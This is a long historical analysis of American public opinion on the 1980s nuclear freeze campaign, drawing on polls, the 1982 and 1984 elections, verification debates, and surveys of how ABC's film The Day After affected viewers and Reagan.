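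A freeze treaty would probably have started out better placed than SALT II, because it was easier to explain and its sponsors had campaigned for it in public. But it would also have needed long annexes on aircraft, spare parts and inspection, and opponents would have gone through them line by line. The 72 per cent had agreed to a fair and verifiable halt in principle. It would be rash to assume that more than a bare majority would have kept supporting the treaty through a ratification fight.

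### How people could distrust Moscow and still want an agreement

Americans disliked the Soviet Union much more in 1982 than they had in the mid-1970s. The share who gave it an unfavourable score on a ten-point scale rose from 36 per cent in March 1974 to 61 per cent in March 1982. Over roughly the same period, they became keener on negotiating with it. Smith reports that the share who wanted a major effort to improve relations rose from 33 per cent in 1973 to 60 per cent in 1984. The share who wanted a major effort to reach agreement on nuclear arms rose from 58 per cent in 1975 to 71 per cent in 1984.

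Smith's two articles give different starting points for the first series. The tables in his digest of polls date the 33 per cent to June 1974 and attribute the question to Roper. They also show 47 per cent in June 1980, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and 46 per cent in 1981. So about half of the rise came before most Americans had heard of the freeze campaign. Roper's respondents rated each item on a list separately, without having to choose among them, so the series is better evidence of what people approved of than of what they cared about most.

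Many people who wanted a nuclear agreement did not trust the Russians to keep it. In September 1979, NBC and the Associated Press found 62 per cent in favour of a new agreement, but 71 per cent said no when asked whether the Russians could be trusted to live up to agreements of this kind. At least 33 per cent of the public therefore held both views.

Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble offered an explanation in *Public mood*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1984. Surveys showed that Americans now thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Most still opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviet Union in black and white and did not want an assertive policy towards it. Yankelovich and Doble granted that some of these opinions contradicted each other, but they thought the opinions reflected a practical attitude and that the public was ready for more far-reaching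 arms control than it had been offered.

These views are less contradictory than they first appear. If nobody can win a nuclear war, an agreement that makes one less likely is worth having even with an enemy. People who want an agreement with someone they don't trust will naturally ask for a way to check it. On this account, the demand for verification came from the same beliefs as the demand for a freeze, and critics were wrong to take it as a sign that support for a freeze was insincere.

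Yankelovich and Doble's conclusion about public readiness is more doubtful. They inferred it from the general mood, but the general mood had also been favourable in 1979, while SALT II lost support. In 1988, Yankelovich worked on a project that combined polls with month-long forums in four cities, and it found the public wary. Most Americans wanted to keep the country militarily strong and guard against Soviet manipulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shift Found in American View of Soviets*. "The American public does not want instant detente," Yankelovich said. Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed the INF Treaty by then, so distrust of Moscow had persisted even after a major agreement.

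### Was the United States behind in 1982?

In a paper for the Heritage Foundation, Barlow argued that it was. "Throw-weight" in the table means the weight of the warheads and warhead compartment that missiles can carry.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 | Soviet Union, 1.3 to 1 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 | Soviet Union, 1.9 to 1 |
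| Bombers, long and medium range | 376 | 835 | Soviet Union, 2.2 to 1 |
| Throw-weight, million pounds | 3.3 | 12.0 | Soviet Union, 3.7 to 1 |
| Warheads | About 9,000 | About 7,500 | United States, 1.2 to 1 |
| Equivalent megatons | 2,107 | 8,440 | Soviet Union, 4.0 to 1 |

Some of these comparisons are less sound than they look. Barlow counted medium-range bombers, yet he also cited a 1978 study for the Pentagon that projected a clear American advantage in intercontinental bombers. If both the count and the projection are right, at least 459 of the 835 Soviet bombers were medium-range aircraft, which mattered to Europe and Asia but were a poor comparison for American bombers built to reach the Soviet Union. Even without bombers, the Soviet Union still leads by 2,387 launchers to 1,572.

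Equivalent megatonnage measures how much city and industry an arsenal could destroy. The formula raises the yield of each warhead, in megatons, to the power of two-thirds and adds up the results. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so one eight-megaton warhead counts as four equivalent megatons, half as much as eight one-megaton warheads. Even this formula overstates the value of very large warheads, since anything much above a megaton destroys an area bigger than most targets. Barlow acknowledged in a footnote that other formulas would give different figures. Soviet warheads tended to be larger, so the four-to-one ratio overstates what the Soviet Union gained from them.

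The more basic disagreement was about what the weapons were for. Barlow assumed that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most American land-based missiles, a majority of the bombers and almost half of the missile submarines. More than half the submarines would survive, with something like 260 missiles, many carrying several warheads. It is hard to see how a freeze would have invited an attack, as Weinberger claimed, if the United States could still have retaliated with those missiles. Barlow replied that the United States also needed to be able to destroy Soviet military targets after being hit, a task that depends much more on the number and accuracy of the weapons.

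In Europe, what the majorities had agreed to depended on whether aircraft were counted. According to Time, the Soviet Union claimed that the two sides were already roughly equal in medium-range missiles and aircraft, and proposed that each freeze its forces at that level. If only missiles counted, a freeze before the end of 1983 would have left NATO with nothing to match the Soviet SS-20.

In 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union had parity in the sense that each could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, which is what freeze campaigners mostly meant by the word. The two countries were not equal in launchers, throw-weight or missiles based in Europe, and Reagan's case was stronger when he talked about those measures. Campaigners also warned, according to The Texas Observer (1982), that the planned American weapons would upset the existing balance and give the Soviet Union a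 reason to build more of its own. If so, Americans who wanted to delay a freeze until their country had caught up might have waited a long time.

In a CBS/New York Times poll in February 1981, 52 per cent of respondents said the United States should be militarily superior to the Soviet Union, and 39 per cent said the two should be about equal. For some supporters of the freeze, then, stopping at parity was already a compromise.

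Reagan may have made that compromise easier to accept. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs credited him with making the public feel more militarily secure by 1982, partly through higher defence spending. Polling on general military strength supports this, as the share who thought Russia was stronger fell from 49 per cent in February 1981 to 38 per cent in March 1982. But the share who thought the United States was behind in nuclear weapons barely changed in Roper's polls, from 43 per cent in the autumn of 1980 to 41 per cent in April 1982. Reassurance about the balance is therefore a weak explanation for the freeze's popularity.

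### Could anyone have verified a halt in production?

Most of the checking would have relied on satellites, radars and listening posts, which were good at finding large objects in fixed places, such as missile silos. Barlow pointed out that they could not show whether a missile had one warhead or a dozen, or whether engineers had improved its guidance software. They might also miss hidden missiles or a small secret production line.

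Herbert Scoville, president of the Arms Control Association, shared Forsberg's view that a total halt would be easier to check than a partial one. A simple rule does make evidence easier to interpret, but someone still has to collect it, so this is a good argument only for things that a satellite can see.

Some scientists who favoured the idea dealt with the problem by proposing to freeze less. The Federation of American Scientists drafted a model freeze that would close the final assembly plants for missiles but let both countries keep making and installing missile components. The scientists accepted that a treaty could stop only what the two sides could agree on and verify. Their draft was still recognisably a freeze, but narrower than the complete halt in Forsberg's Call, and most voters would not have known the difference.

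On-site inspection would have helped monitor factories. Barlow asked why the campaign had not made it a requirement, and suspected that the Soviet leadership would never accept inspection on the scale a freeze needed. Most people in Gallup's 1983 poll shared his doubt. But Barlow conceded that inspection cannot guarantee catching a country determined to cheat. If verification requires such a guarantee, no arms agreement is verifiable, including the deep reductions the Reagan administration said it preferred.

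A more useful standard for verification is that neither side could cheat enough to matter before the other found out. A freeze on large missiles, submarines and bombers would have come close to meeting it, because a country has to test them, assemble them in big plants and base them somewhere. A freeze on warheads and the material inside them would not have met it with the methods of 1982. Pollsters asked about a "verifiable" freeze without telling people which of these they meant. Respondents thinking of missiles had agreed to something the two governments could largely have checked, while those who also expected a sure count of warheads had agreed to something nobody yet knew how to provide.

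## Did people care enough to vote on it?

Most supporters of a freeze did not care about it enough to let it decide their vote. In mid-October 1982, about two weeks before the state ballots, close to 70 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze. But when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, only 3 per cent named the danger of war, while 61 per cent named unemployment. Concern about war grew over the next two years, but it did not clearly overtake concern about unemployment until after Reagan was re-elected.

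### The most important problem

Gallup asked "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and let people answer in their own words. This is a hard test of salience, because people have to name nuclear war unprompted and rank it above every other problem. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* reprints the results from October 1982 onwards. Gallup recorded up to three answers per person, so a poll's figures can total more than 100 per cent. The table adds two later reports of Gallup results, from the Los Angeles Times (1985) and from The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from a 2026 book that presents the freeze as a model for campaigners against AI.

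| Date | War, nuclear war, international tensions | Unemployment | Cost of living |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1982 | 3% | 61% | 18% |
| April 1983 | 11% | 54% | 18% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 41% | 12% |
| December 1983, according to The Nation | 24% | Not given | Not given |
| February 1984 | 11% | 29% | 10% |
| January 1985 | 27% | 20% | 11% |
| June 1985, date of report | 23% | 21% | 11% |

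The December 1983 figure of 24 per cent needs the most care. The Nation reports that the share naming nuclear war had nearly quadrupled since July, putting it in first place, and attributes the rise to discussion of *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast in November. The Sourcebook has no column for that December, so it can't be used to check the figure. July was also an unusually low starting point, since "nearly quadrupled" implies six or seven per cent, well below the 11 per cent of April. Measured from October, the rise was ten points.

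The first-place ranking in December is harder to reconcile with the rest of the series. Unemployment stood at 41 per cent in October and 29 per cent in February, so it would have had to fall below 24 per cent in December and then rise again. Gallup may have grouped the answers differently that month. The Sourcebook lists "international problems; foreign affairs" separately from war, at 7 per cent in October and 11 per cent in February. Combining the two categories gives at most 21 per cent in October and 22 per cent in February, so 24 per cent in December would hardly be a rise.

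Another poll suggests some increase. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a University of Chicago master's thesis (Powell, 2023), collected 69 surveys from 1982 to 1994 that asked for the country's main concern. In one dated 8 December 1983, 18 per cent gave an answer about nuclear war, twice the average for that year, while 52 per cent gave an economic one. So the December rise was probably real but less than fourfold, and it had gone by the second week of February.

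The larger rise came a year later. In January 1985 war led unemployment by 27 to 20, and it was still slightly ahead that summer. By then the freeze campaign was past its peak and the election was over. War rose partly because people had less reason to worry about jobs, which can move an issue up this list even if nobody becomes more frightened of it. The unemployment rate had averaged 9.6 per cent in 1982 and 7.4 per cent in 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported on another poll in which concern about nuclear war grew as economic worries faded.

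Gallup's category of international tensions also covered more than nuclear weapons. In January 1986, 30 per cent of people named a problem in that category, but only 11 per cent named nuclear war and the arms race, while 6 per cent named terrorism and 5 per cent the Middle East, according to the Los Angeles Times news column *The Nation* (1986). Each figure in the table therefore overstates how many people had nuclear weapons in mind, though not necessarily by as much, because terrorism may have been a greater concern that winter than in earlier years.

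### Worry when an interviewer raised the subject

People seemed much more worried about nuclear war when the interviewer brought it up. In polls for Time, the firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White read people a list of problems and asked whether each worried them a lot, a little or not at all. Powell reports that 51 per cent worried "a lot" about nuclear war in June 1983. The figure rose to 59 per cent in September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60 per cent in December.

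In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 19 per cent said they often thought and worried about nuclear war, while 49 per cent said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. The figures were almost the same in autumn 1981, at 18 and 47 per cent, even though the freeze campaign grew a great deal between the two polls.

The share of the public worried about nuclear war in 1982 and 1983 was 60 per cent, 19 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on the question. These results are consistent, because a person can find nuclear war frightening when someone brings it up, seldom think about it otherwise, and consider unemployment more pressing. The lower figures are more useful for predicting votes, since nobody prompts people with a list of dangers when they vote.

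The psychologist Susan Fiske reached a similar view in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a review of more than 50 studies. She put support for a mutual freeze at 77 per cent, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. Most people expected to die if a nuclear war came, and respondents in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Yet people seldom worried about it, and most did not write to politicians, join or give money to an organisation, or even sign a petition.

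Fiske noted that this was less strange than it looked, because most people do very little about any political issue beyond voting. She also found no evidence that people expected their own actions to have any effect. Someone without that expectation could care a good deal about nuclear war and still do nothing, so inaction is weaker evidence of indifference than the answers to Gallup's question.

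### Did people expect a nuclear war?

Powell also gathered 44 poll questions, asked between 1980 and 1991, about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable, and averaged the results for each year. The share who said yes was 40.25 per cent in 1982, about 39 per cent in 1983, the year of the film *The Day After*, and 22.5 per cent in 1991. Powell concluded that the expectation of nuclear war had peaked before the film and that the film did nothing to raise it.

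The questions were too different for the averages to support such a fine comparison. One was about war between the United States and Russia within five to ten years, and Powell added the 26 per cent who thought it "fairly likely" to the 17 per cent who thought it "very likely". Another was about "the next few years", and a third was about whether nuclear war was inevitable, with no time limit. Someone could think a war likely within fifteen years but unlikely within three.

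Changing the mix of questions can therefore move an average even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose one question always gets 60 per cent and another always gets 30. The average will be 45 per cent in a year when pollsters ask both, and 30 per cent when they ask only the second. Real poll results differed by similar amounts. Near the end of 1981, 63 per cent of Americans told Time that they saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years, 23 points above Powell's average for 1982.

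The problem is clearest in the lowest average, 12.5 per cent in 1986, which comes from two questions in one survey, one about war with the Soviet Union and one about war with China. Powell reasonably treats it as an anomaly. The 1.5-point drop between 1982 and 1983 deserves no more weight, since the 1983 figure is based on only seven questions. The long decline to 1991 is more believable, because it is large and relations between the superpowers had improved a great deal, but its exact size is uncertain.

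### Concern and despair

Expecting a nuclear war is also different from wanting to do something about it. Diamond and Bachman separated the two using data from Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high-school seniors. They measured *nuclear concern* mainly by how often students worried about the risk of nuclear war. Students scored high on *nuclear despair* if they thought nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and humanity would probably not survive.

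*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that concern and despair were almost unrelated. Students who were more concerned tended to be interested in government, to believe they could influence politics, and to worry about other social issues. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, like the adults who wanted a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined. Despair was associated with low self-esteem, political alienation and poor mental health. Powell quotes a further finding that despairing students avoided mainstream politics.

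These are correlations. Despair about nuclear war may have put some teenagers off politics, but teenagers who already felt alienated may instead have taken a darker view of everything, including nuclear war. The findings also cover only young people. If older adults were at all similar, though, Powell's averages measure something closer to despair than concern, and a fall in them would not mean people were losing interest in arms control.

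In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman found that students tended over time to decide that nuclear war was not an imminent problem, and did not become more fatalistic. They suggested that campaigners might have more influence by arguing that war could come soon than by describing how terrible it would be. That advice fits the evidence that most people already expected a nuclear war to kill them. But it also risks encouraging despair, because the belief that annihilation is likely was half of the definition of despair.

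### The congressional races of 1982

Freeze supporters had their first chance to affect a national election in November 1982. The Republicans lost 26 House seats, falling from 192 to 166. Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Post Election Study* (1984), prepared for the House Republicans' campaign committee, presents these results alongside the unemployment rate, which was higher than in any other election year since 1940. Pro-freeze political committees may have helped in particular races, but the recession is enough to explain losses on this scale. For every person who named war as the country's main problem, twenty named unemployment.

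The new House was still somewhat friendlier to a freeze. If a fifth of the 435 members were new, the six-point gap that CBS found between new members and incumbents comes to about five votes. The House had rejected a freeze by two votes in August, so five votes could have reversed that result. But they can't explain the margin in May 1983, when, according to The Nation, the resolution passed by 278 to 149. Many incumbents must also have voted for it, and the amendments had made that easier.

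Voters angry about unemployment may therefore have helped the freeze in Congress without intending to. Two years later the economy had recovered, and voting based on the economy hurt the freeze's allies.

### Mondale's defeat in 1984

Every major candidate for the Democratic nomination in 1984 endorsed a freeze. Walter Mondale won the nomination and then lost 49 states to Reagan, who had opposed a freeze throughout. Mondale's defeat made it easy to conclude that the country had rejected the freeze.

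The polls make that conclusion hard to defend. The National Election Studies, a University of Michigan survey, interviewed 2,257 people before the election and most of them again afterwards. Of those who voted, 58 per cent chose Reagan. About 72 per cent of adults had favoured a freeze in May 1983. If the same share of voters favoured one at the election, at least 30 per cent of voters (72 + 58 − 100) both wanted a freeze and voted for Reagan. That is more than half of his voters. With Fiske's figure of 77 per cent, the share would be at least three-fifths.

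Reagan's voters did disagree with Mondale's about the Soviet Union. Fifty-two per cent wanted the United States to get tougher with Russia, and 23 per cent wanted more cooperation. The Democrats and independents who voted for Reagan divided in nearly the same way, 49 per cent to 26. Mondale's voters were about half as likely to want a tougher line. This is the best evidence that foreign policy lost Mondale votes, though some people probably took their view of Russia from the candidate they already preferred. Many Americans distrusted Moscow and still wanted an agreement with it, so support for a tougher line is not evidence of opposition to a freeze.

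The economy is a much better supported explanation. A New York Times–CBS News poll found that most voters considered the economy most important and that those voters heavily favored Reagan, according to *Nov 7 1984 Reagan wins big* (2008), The Daily Princetonian's reprint of its election report. Time reported that 49 per cent of voters in exit polls said they were better off than four years earlier.

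Market Opinion Research telephoned 3,000 people later that November and asked which issues had been important to them. Seventeen per cent said the economy, 14 per cent taxes, 11 per cent the nuclear arms race and 9 per cent defence. The figures are low, with even the economy far short of a majority, probably because people had to think of the issues themselves. The arms race was clearly no longer the fringe concern it had been in October 1982. In the National Election Studies, too, 16 per cent of people named disarmament among the country's main problems and 12 per cent named nuclear war.

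Eleven per cent was still too few to decide the election. Reagan led Mondale by 17 points among voters in the National Election Studies. Each switch from Reagan to Mondale would have cut that lead by two votes, so about 8.5 per cent of all voters would have had to switch to erase it. If only the 11 per cent who cared about the arms race were open to persuasion on it, roughly three-quarters of them would have had to switch from Reagan to Mondale. But many of them were surely voting for Mondale already, and some must have preferred Reagan's approach.

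Few people thought the Democrats were campaigning mainly on nuclear arms. When Market Opinion Research asked half its sample for the party's main messages, 22 per cent mentioned raising taxes and only 9 per cent mentioned nuclear arms control. Mondale did raise the subject in *The Second Presidential Debate of 1984*, when he said Reagan had taken three years to learn that most Soviet missiles were based on land. But he was attacking Reagan's competence, and the debate was in October. Two-thirds of voters said they had decided before September.

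Reagan had also made it easier for supporters of a freeze to vote for him. He had been saying since April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". By the election, 49 per cent of people told Market Opinion Research that the Republican position on nuclear arms control attracted them to the party, while 28 per cent said it put them off. The question did not describe the position, so some of the 49 per cent may have been thinking of arms reductions and others of a military build-up. The party's "tough-minded approach toward the Soviet Union" attracted 57 per cent and put off 21 per cent.

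The National Election Studies provide a further hint. Interviewers asked people whether each candidate had ever made them feel afraid. Forty-seven per cent of Mondale's voters said Reagan had. Only 11 per cent of Reagan's voters said Reagan had, while 30 per cent said Mondale had. The question did not mention nuclear war, and people tend to think well of the candidate they have chosen. Still, a campaign that relied on fear of Reagan had little to offer voters who were not afraid of him.

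The economy best explains why Reagan won, and his talk of peace helps explain why people who wanted a freeze could still vote for him. But the public still wanted an arms agreement. In November 1984, a poll asked which of seven issues would need the most attention from the government in the coming year. Nuclear arms control was chosen by 18 per cent, the same share as unemployment and slightly less than the 21 per cent who chose the budget deficit.

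The election still hurt the campaign. It had begun with a proposal that won in towns Reagan carried, but by the end of 1984 it was tied to the losing party. Kehler later regretted allying it with politicians who, in his view, had signed on only to express dissatisfaction with Reagan.

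## Did The Day After change what the public, or Reagan, thought?

*The Day After* did not noticeably raise support for a freeze, though the film and its publicity probably made people think more about nuclear war for a while. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Researchers who compared opinion before and after found little change in the policies people wanted. Ronald Reagan saw the film nearly six weeks before it aired and wrote that it depressed him. It may have strengthened his wish to avoid a nuclear war, but he already held the main views that later writers said it gave him.

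### What viewers saw

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. According to Overpeck's history of the film's production and reception, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012), he wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people rather than to a president in a bunker. The screenwriter Edward Hume and the director Nicholas Meyer set the story in Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence, a region with many missile silos.

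For the first hour of the film, a surgeon, an airman and a farming family preparing for a wedding go about their lives while news bulletins report a growing crisis in Germany. American missiles then launch, and Soviet missiles arrive soon afterwards. The attack lasts about three minutes. The survivors spend the rest of the film dying of radiation sickness, and farmers scoff at government advice to scrape off several inches of poisoned soil and start planting again. A closing caption warns viewers that a real attack would probably be worse.

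ABC called the film apolitical. The Defense Department would help only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, and the film-makers refused. They also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles. But Hume had drawn on *The Fate of the Earth* and *The Last Epidemic*, which had both already helped the freeze movement. Meyer also told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar", referring to official claims that Americans could survive a nuclear war.

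Still, no character in the film argues for a freeze or even objects to nuclear weapons. Viewers saw why a nuclear war would be terrible, but they had to decide for themselves which policy would prevent one.

### The fight over what it meant

Freeze groups obtained copies of the film months before it aired and organised viewing parties through churches, schools and colleges. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," said Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War. Physicians for Social Responsibility got its members onto more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. Another group set up a free telephone line, 800-NUCLEAR, but ABC refused to show the group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

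Conservatives attacked the film, many without having seen it. The evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded airtime for supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by being able to retaliate. His organisation, the Moral Majority, threatened to boycott the advertisers. ABC sold every slot anyway, reportedly for less than its asking price of $135,000 for thirty seconds. Overpeck thinks the row added to the audience, which was tens of millions larger than expected.

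In a memorandum to Reagan's adviser Edwin Meese, also titled *The Day After*, Kevin Hopkins (1983) advised against attacking the film. Hopkins ran the White House Office of Policy Information and had found the film "well-done and powerful". He attached a draft newspaper article telling conservatives not to complain about the film's quality or politics, and not to argue about how bad a nuclear war would be. He wrote that a full-scale nuclear war would end civilisation and that nobody could win it.

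Hopkins wanted to turn the film against the freeze instead. He drafted a five-minute television address for Reagan to give just before it began, pointing out that everything in the film could still happen under a freeze, since both sides would keep thousands of warheads. This was a good argument, although freeze campaigners had always described a freeze as a first step towards reductions. In his article he made a weaker argument, imagining that Reagan declared a *unilateral* freeze and that this emboldened the Soviet Union to start the war in the film. The campaign had never asked for a unilateral freeze, and fewer than a quarter of Americans would have supported one.

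Reagan did not give the address. On 9 November, according to Powell, a National Security Council official set out a wider plan: talking points for Reagan's appointees and friendly columnists, a briefing paper for the press, and a guide for military base commanders on answering questions about the film.

According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, the White House also worked with ABC on the live discussion that followed the film, part of the network's *Viewpoint* series. George Shultz, the secretary of state, spoke first and said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, which was why the United States had a policy of deterrence and wanted fewer weapons. When the presenter, Ted Koppel, asked him what ordinary citizens could do, Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies.

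The panel that followed included the astronomer Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary Robert McNamara, the conservative editor William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. Sagan said that a real war would be even worse than the film. Kissinger asked, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" Someone in the audience objected, as Hopkins had, that a freeze would not have prevented anything in the film, and Sagan replied that a freeze would be an excellent first step. One schoolboy told The New York Times that the panel upset him more than the film, because the experts could not agree.

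The Day After did not cause the expected panic. ABC received about 1,000 calls, most of them supporting the film, and the helplines for distressed viewers received few calls. Some children asked when the scary part would start, while others were frightened or despondent.

### What the surveys found

For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. People's views of nuclear war and American armaments did not shift. The researchers also examined contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons. They were surprised by one change, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect in Reagan's favour, meaning that people supported the president more, as they often do when the country seems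 to be in danger.

Overpeck cites two other polls with similar results. In one, from George Washington University, support for the freeze movement stayed the same. William Adams, one of the researchers behind the telephone surveys, worked at that university, so this is probably the same evidence reported twice. In the other, published in Time, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after the film, and more thought a nuclear war unlikely.

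Fear may have driven people towards the president, but Shultz's reassurance may have too. He spoke immediately after the film, so people surveyed by telephone later that evening may have been reacting to him as much as to the film's attack on Kansas, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak asked about people's feelings and intentions, which most of the polls had ignored. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), they surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one, had less desire to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

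This combination is odd, because people who feel less able to prevent a war might be expected to do less about it. The results partly support Forsberg's 1979 warning that people who heard only about the horrors of nuclear war would become hopeless. But she had expected hopelessness to stop people from acting, and here people's intentions to act increased. Schofield and Pavelchak measured only these intentions, which may not have lasted, and telling an interviewer that you mean to join a group is much easier than joining one.

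Many of the changes occurred across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to the film's impact. In a 1985 panel study, *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman similarly found that the surrounding coverage had more effect than the film. They found that the film and coverage together did more to inform people and raise their concern about nuclear war than to change their views on policy.

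The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Crossen and colleagues found no change in views on arms, and Feldman and Sigelman found little. Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in mood, salience and intentions. Someone can think about nuclear war more often and still want the same policy. Later polls suggest that the extra attention faded, since the share of people naming nuclear war as the country's main problem rose in December 1983 but had fallen back by February.

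Adams ran a similar test in 1987 on *Amerika*, a heavily publicised ABC miniseries about a Soviet occupation of the United States, in which the occupying troops travelled under a United Nations flag. One of the survey's questions was whether the United Nations was doing a good job, and opinion on it again barely changed. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 1987), 49 per cent of his sample thought so before the miniseries and 50 per cent after it.

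### Why the film's own effect is hard to measure

People chose whether to watch *The Day After*, and those who did were probably already more interested in nuclear war. Suppose that 80 per cent of viewers and 64 per cent of non-viewers favoured a freeze after the broadcast. That 16-point gap would not show that the film changed anyone's mind, because it could have existed before the broadcast. A panel survey helps because researchers can compare how much each group changed, but people who chose to watch may also have been readier to change their minds.

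Many viewers also interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda to condition Americans to disarm, while the Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would wake people up.

The survey also could not measure the effect of publicity before the broadcast. By the time Crossen and colleagues made their first calls, the film had been in the news for weeks, and some people had already read descriptions of its worst scenes. If that coverage had changed their minds in October, a survey on the evening of 20 November would have counted the new opinion as the starting point. The design could detect only what the film added in a few hours, so it would also have missed anyone who changed their mind after arguing about it at work the next day.

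Support for a freeze also had little room to grow. It stood at about 72 per cent in May 1983, leaving 28 per cent who were opposed or undecided, so for support to rise by even four points, one in seven of them would have had to start supporting it. A rise of that size would have been hard to detect, because chance alone can produce a difference of about four points between two surveys of 1,000 people each. If only half the public watched the film and only viewers changed their views, support among viewers would have had to rise by eight points to lift the national figure by four. The surveys are good evidence against a large shift towards the freeze, but they cannot rule out a small one.

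A reasonable guess is that half of adults watched The Day After. Overpeck says more than half did, based on an audience of about 100 million and an adult population of 172 million, but that is right only if fewer than 14 million of the viewers were children. Crossen and colleagues put the audience at over 80 million, which would mean that less than half of adults watched.

Americans also knew before the film that a nuclear war would be dreadful. In March 1982 the Los Angeles Times asked 1,503 people whether they would want to survive an all-out nuclear war. Fifty-three per cent said they would rather not, and 37 per cent said they would. When the paper asked again in November 1985, 63 per cent said they would rather not. Powell suggests that the film and Sagan's warnings could have contributed to the increase. They may have, but the two polls were more than three years apart, and well before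 ABC aired the film a majority already said they would rather not survive.

### What else happened that autumn

Several other events could have made Americans more afraid of nuclear war, or readier to support their president:

- **1 September:** A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing everyone on board.
- **Late October:** The United States invaded Grenada, a small Caribbean island with a Marxist government, days after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. By the 28th Reagan was recording in his diary that American forces had captured about 700 Cubans.
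- **30 October:** Sagan introduced readers of Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, to "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The supplement had about 80 million readers, so the article may have reached nearly as many people as the film.
- **23 November:** The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany.

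Schofield and Pavelchak did their first interviews in about the first week of November, after the airliner, Grenada and Sagan's article. Those events may have made people more anxious at the start, but they are a poor explanation for a change between the two rounds of interviews. The Soviet walkout from the arms talks is a better one, because it happened three days after the broadcast. The collapse of the talks would naturally make people feel that they could do little to prevent a war. Everyone could hear about it whether or not they had seen the film, so it could have caused some of the changes that appeared across the whole sample.

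The telephone surveys avoided this problem because nothing else of that importance happened between the two sets of calls. They are the best evidence on whether the film changed people's views that night. The household survey is more useful for understanding how the whole episode made people feel.

### Did the film change Reagan?

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on the morning of 10 October. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "powerfully done" and "very effective", and said it "left me greatly depressed". He also noted that ABC had not yet sold any of the film's 25 advertising spots and said he could see why.

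David Craig, a former television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California, argues in his book *Apocalypse Television* that the film helped end the Cold War. He told GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that public opinion shifted only slightly, because it already favoured disarmament, but that historians credit the film with reversing Reagan's rhetoric, tone and policy. Powell also thinks the film "seeded a political conversion" that became visible years later in Reagan's negotiations with Gorbachev.

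The order of events gives this claim some support. Reagan recorded a strong emotional reaction to the film in his diary in October 1983, and he became more conciliatory towards Moscow from that autumn. The diary entry is much better evidence than a recollection from years later, because he had no reason at the time to flatter the film-makers or explain a treaty that did not yet exist.

Reagan supposedly sent Meyer a telegram during those later negotiations saying that the film had played a part, but this is weaker evidence. Powell quotes the telegram from a 2021 book by the historian Andrew Hunt, so the wording is at least second-hand. Even if Reagan sent it, he may just have been complimenting a fellow film-maker.

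The main difficulty for Craig's account is that Reagan already believed nobody could win a nuclear war. He had been saying so since April 1982. Overpeck, citing Reagan's memoirs, reports that the film showed Reagan a nuclear war was unwinnable and that he later sped up research on SDI, his planned missile defence. But he had announced SDI in March 1983, seven months before he saw the film. Craig himself says that Reagan had never shared his military's belief in a winnable war. If so, the film did not need to convince him that such a war was unwinnable, and Craig's argument has to be about what Reagan did afterwards.

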